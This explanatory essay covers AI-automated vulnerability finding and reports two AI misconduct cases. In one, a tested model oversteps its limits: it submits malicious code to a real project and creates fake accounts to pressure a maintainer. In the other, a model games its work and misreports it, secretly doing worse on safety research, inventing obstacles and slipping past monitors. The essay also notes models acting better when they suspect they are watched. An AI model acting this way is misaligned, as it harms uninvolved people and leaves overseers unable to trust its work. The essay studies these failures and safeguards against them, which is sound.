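If people are the bottleneck, an obvious remedy is to give more of the work to the machines, which are fast. ARPA-H says that AIxCC's systems searched 54 million lines of code. That total counts some projects several times (Wireshark appeared in seven challenges), but the 24 projects together contain about 9.6 million lines. The contest lasted six days, while a person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need more than four and a half working years to read those projects once.

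The machines are also cheap to run. In the laboratory experiment, three Claude Code runs on a flaw cost $1.90 on average. ARPA-H contrasts AIxCC's average of $152 per task with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. That comparison overstates the savings, since a bounty normally pays for a new, confirmed flaw in real software. But even if finding and proving such a flaw cost ten times the AIxCC average, a machine would be cheaper than many bounties.

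Automation can also remove the handover between whoever finds a flaw and whoever owns the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can repair it without persuading a volunteer to read a report. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, compared with hundreds in other people's open-source projects. The internal issues may have been much simpler, so this is weak evidence about the quality of the repairs.

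Waiting for people also carries risk, because attackers can use similar models and don't have to check that a patch preserves a program's functions. A defender who insists on reading everything may leave real flaws open for years. The most promising jobs to automate are those with a clear test of success, such as confirming that an input causes a crash or spotting that two reports describe the same bug. Deciding whether a real oddity in a program endangers anyone, as curl's maintainers had to do, is harder to automate.

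### When a model leaves the exercise

Giving a model more of the work usually means letting it do more without asking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute describes the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says that no harm resulted.

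The institute then replayed the scenario to check whether a misunderstanding explained the model's behavior. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when the institute asked about such attacks separately, the model's answers often described them as harmful. A developer relying on those answers would have expected the model not to attack.

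Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. They may have become more careful about other people's property, or behaved well because they suspected they were being watched.

In its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also noted that the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Ordinary customers don't get the model in that state, so the incident is a poor guide to how often it would attack someone in everyday use. The incident is more relevant to automated red-teaming, where a developer may well switch off safeguards because they would stop the model from attacking anything.

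AIxCC's network rules would probably have prevented the incident. A system that can reach only the contest's servers, approved language models and its build tools cannot open accounts on a public website. The restriction works whether or not the model identifies its target correctly, and people can check it before the test begins. It would also have spared the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part.

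### When a model quietly does less

An automated researcher can also fail by doing too little. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research into making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

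The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. A refusal would also have been far more useful to the researchers, because a poor result with an invented excuse looks like an honest failure. After a refusal, they could have changed the task, explained it or given it to someone else.

This kind of shortfall is hard to notice from a single piece of work. The model failed to complete about 84% of the items even when it believed it was doing capabilities research, so any one failure on a safety task would have seemed normal. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behavior. Staff became suspicious when they saw how the model was working, and the matched tasks then showed the size of the gap.

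If an automated red-teamer failed in this way and stopped trying, it would find fewer weaknesses, and the system under test would appear safer than it is. There is no evidence that GPT-Red has done this, and it is rewarded for successful attacks, which gives it a reason to keep trying. This is only partly reassuring, because the gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. AIxCC's organizers had planted 63 flaws themselves, so they could tell when a system missed one, but a developer who asks a model to look for unknown weaknesses has no list to check the results against.
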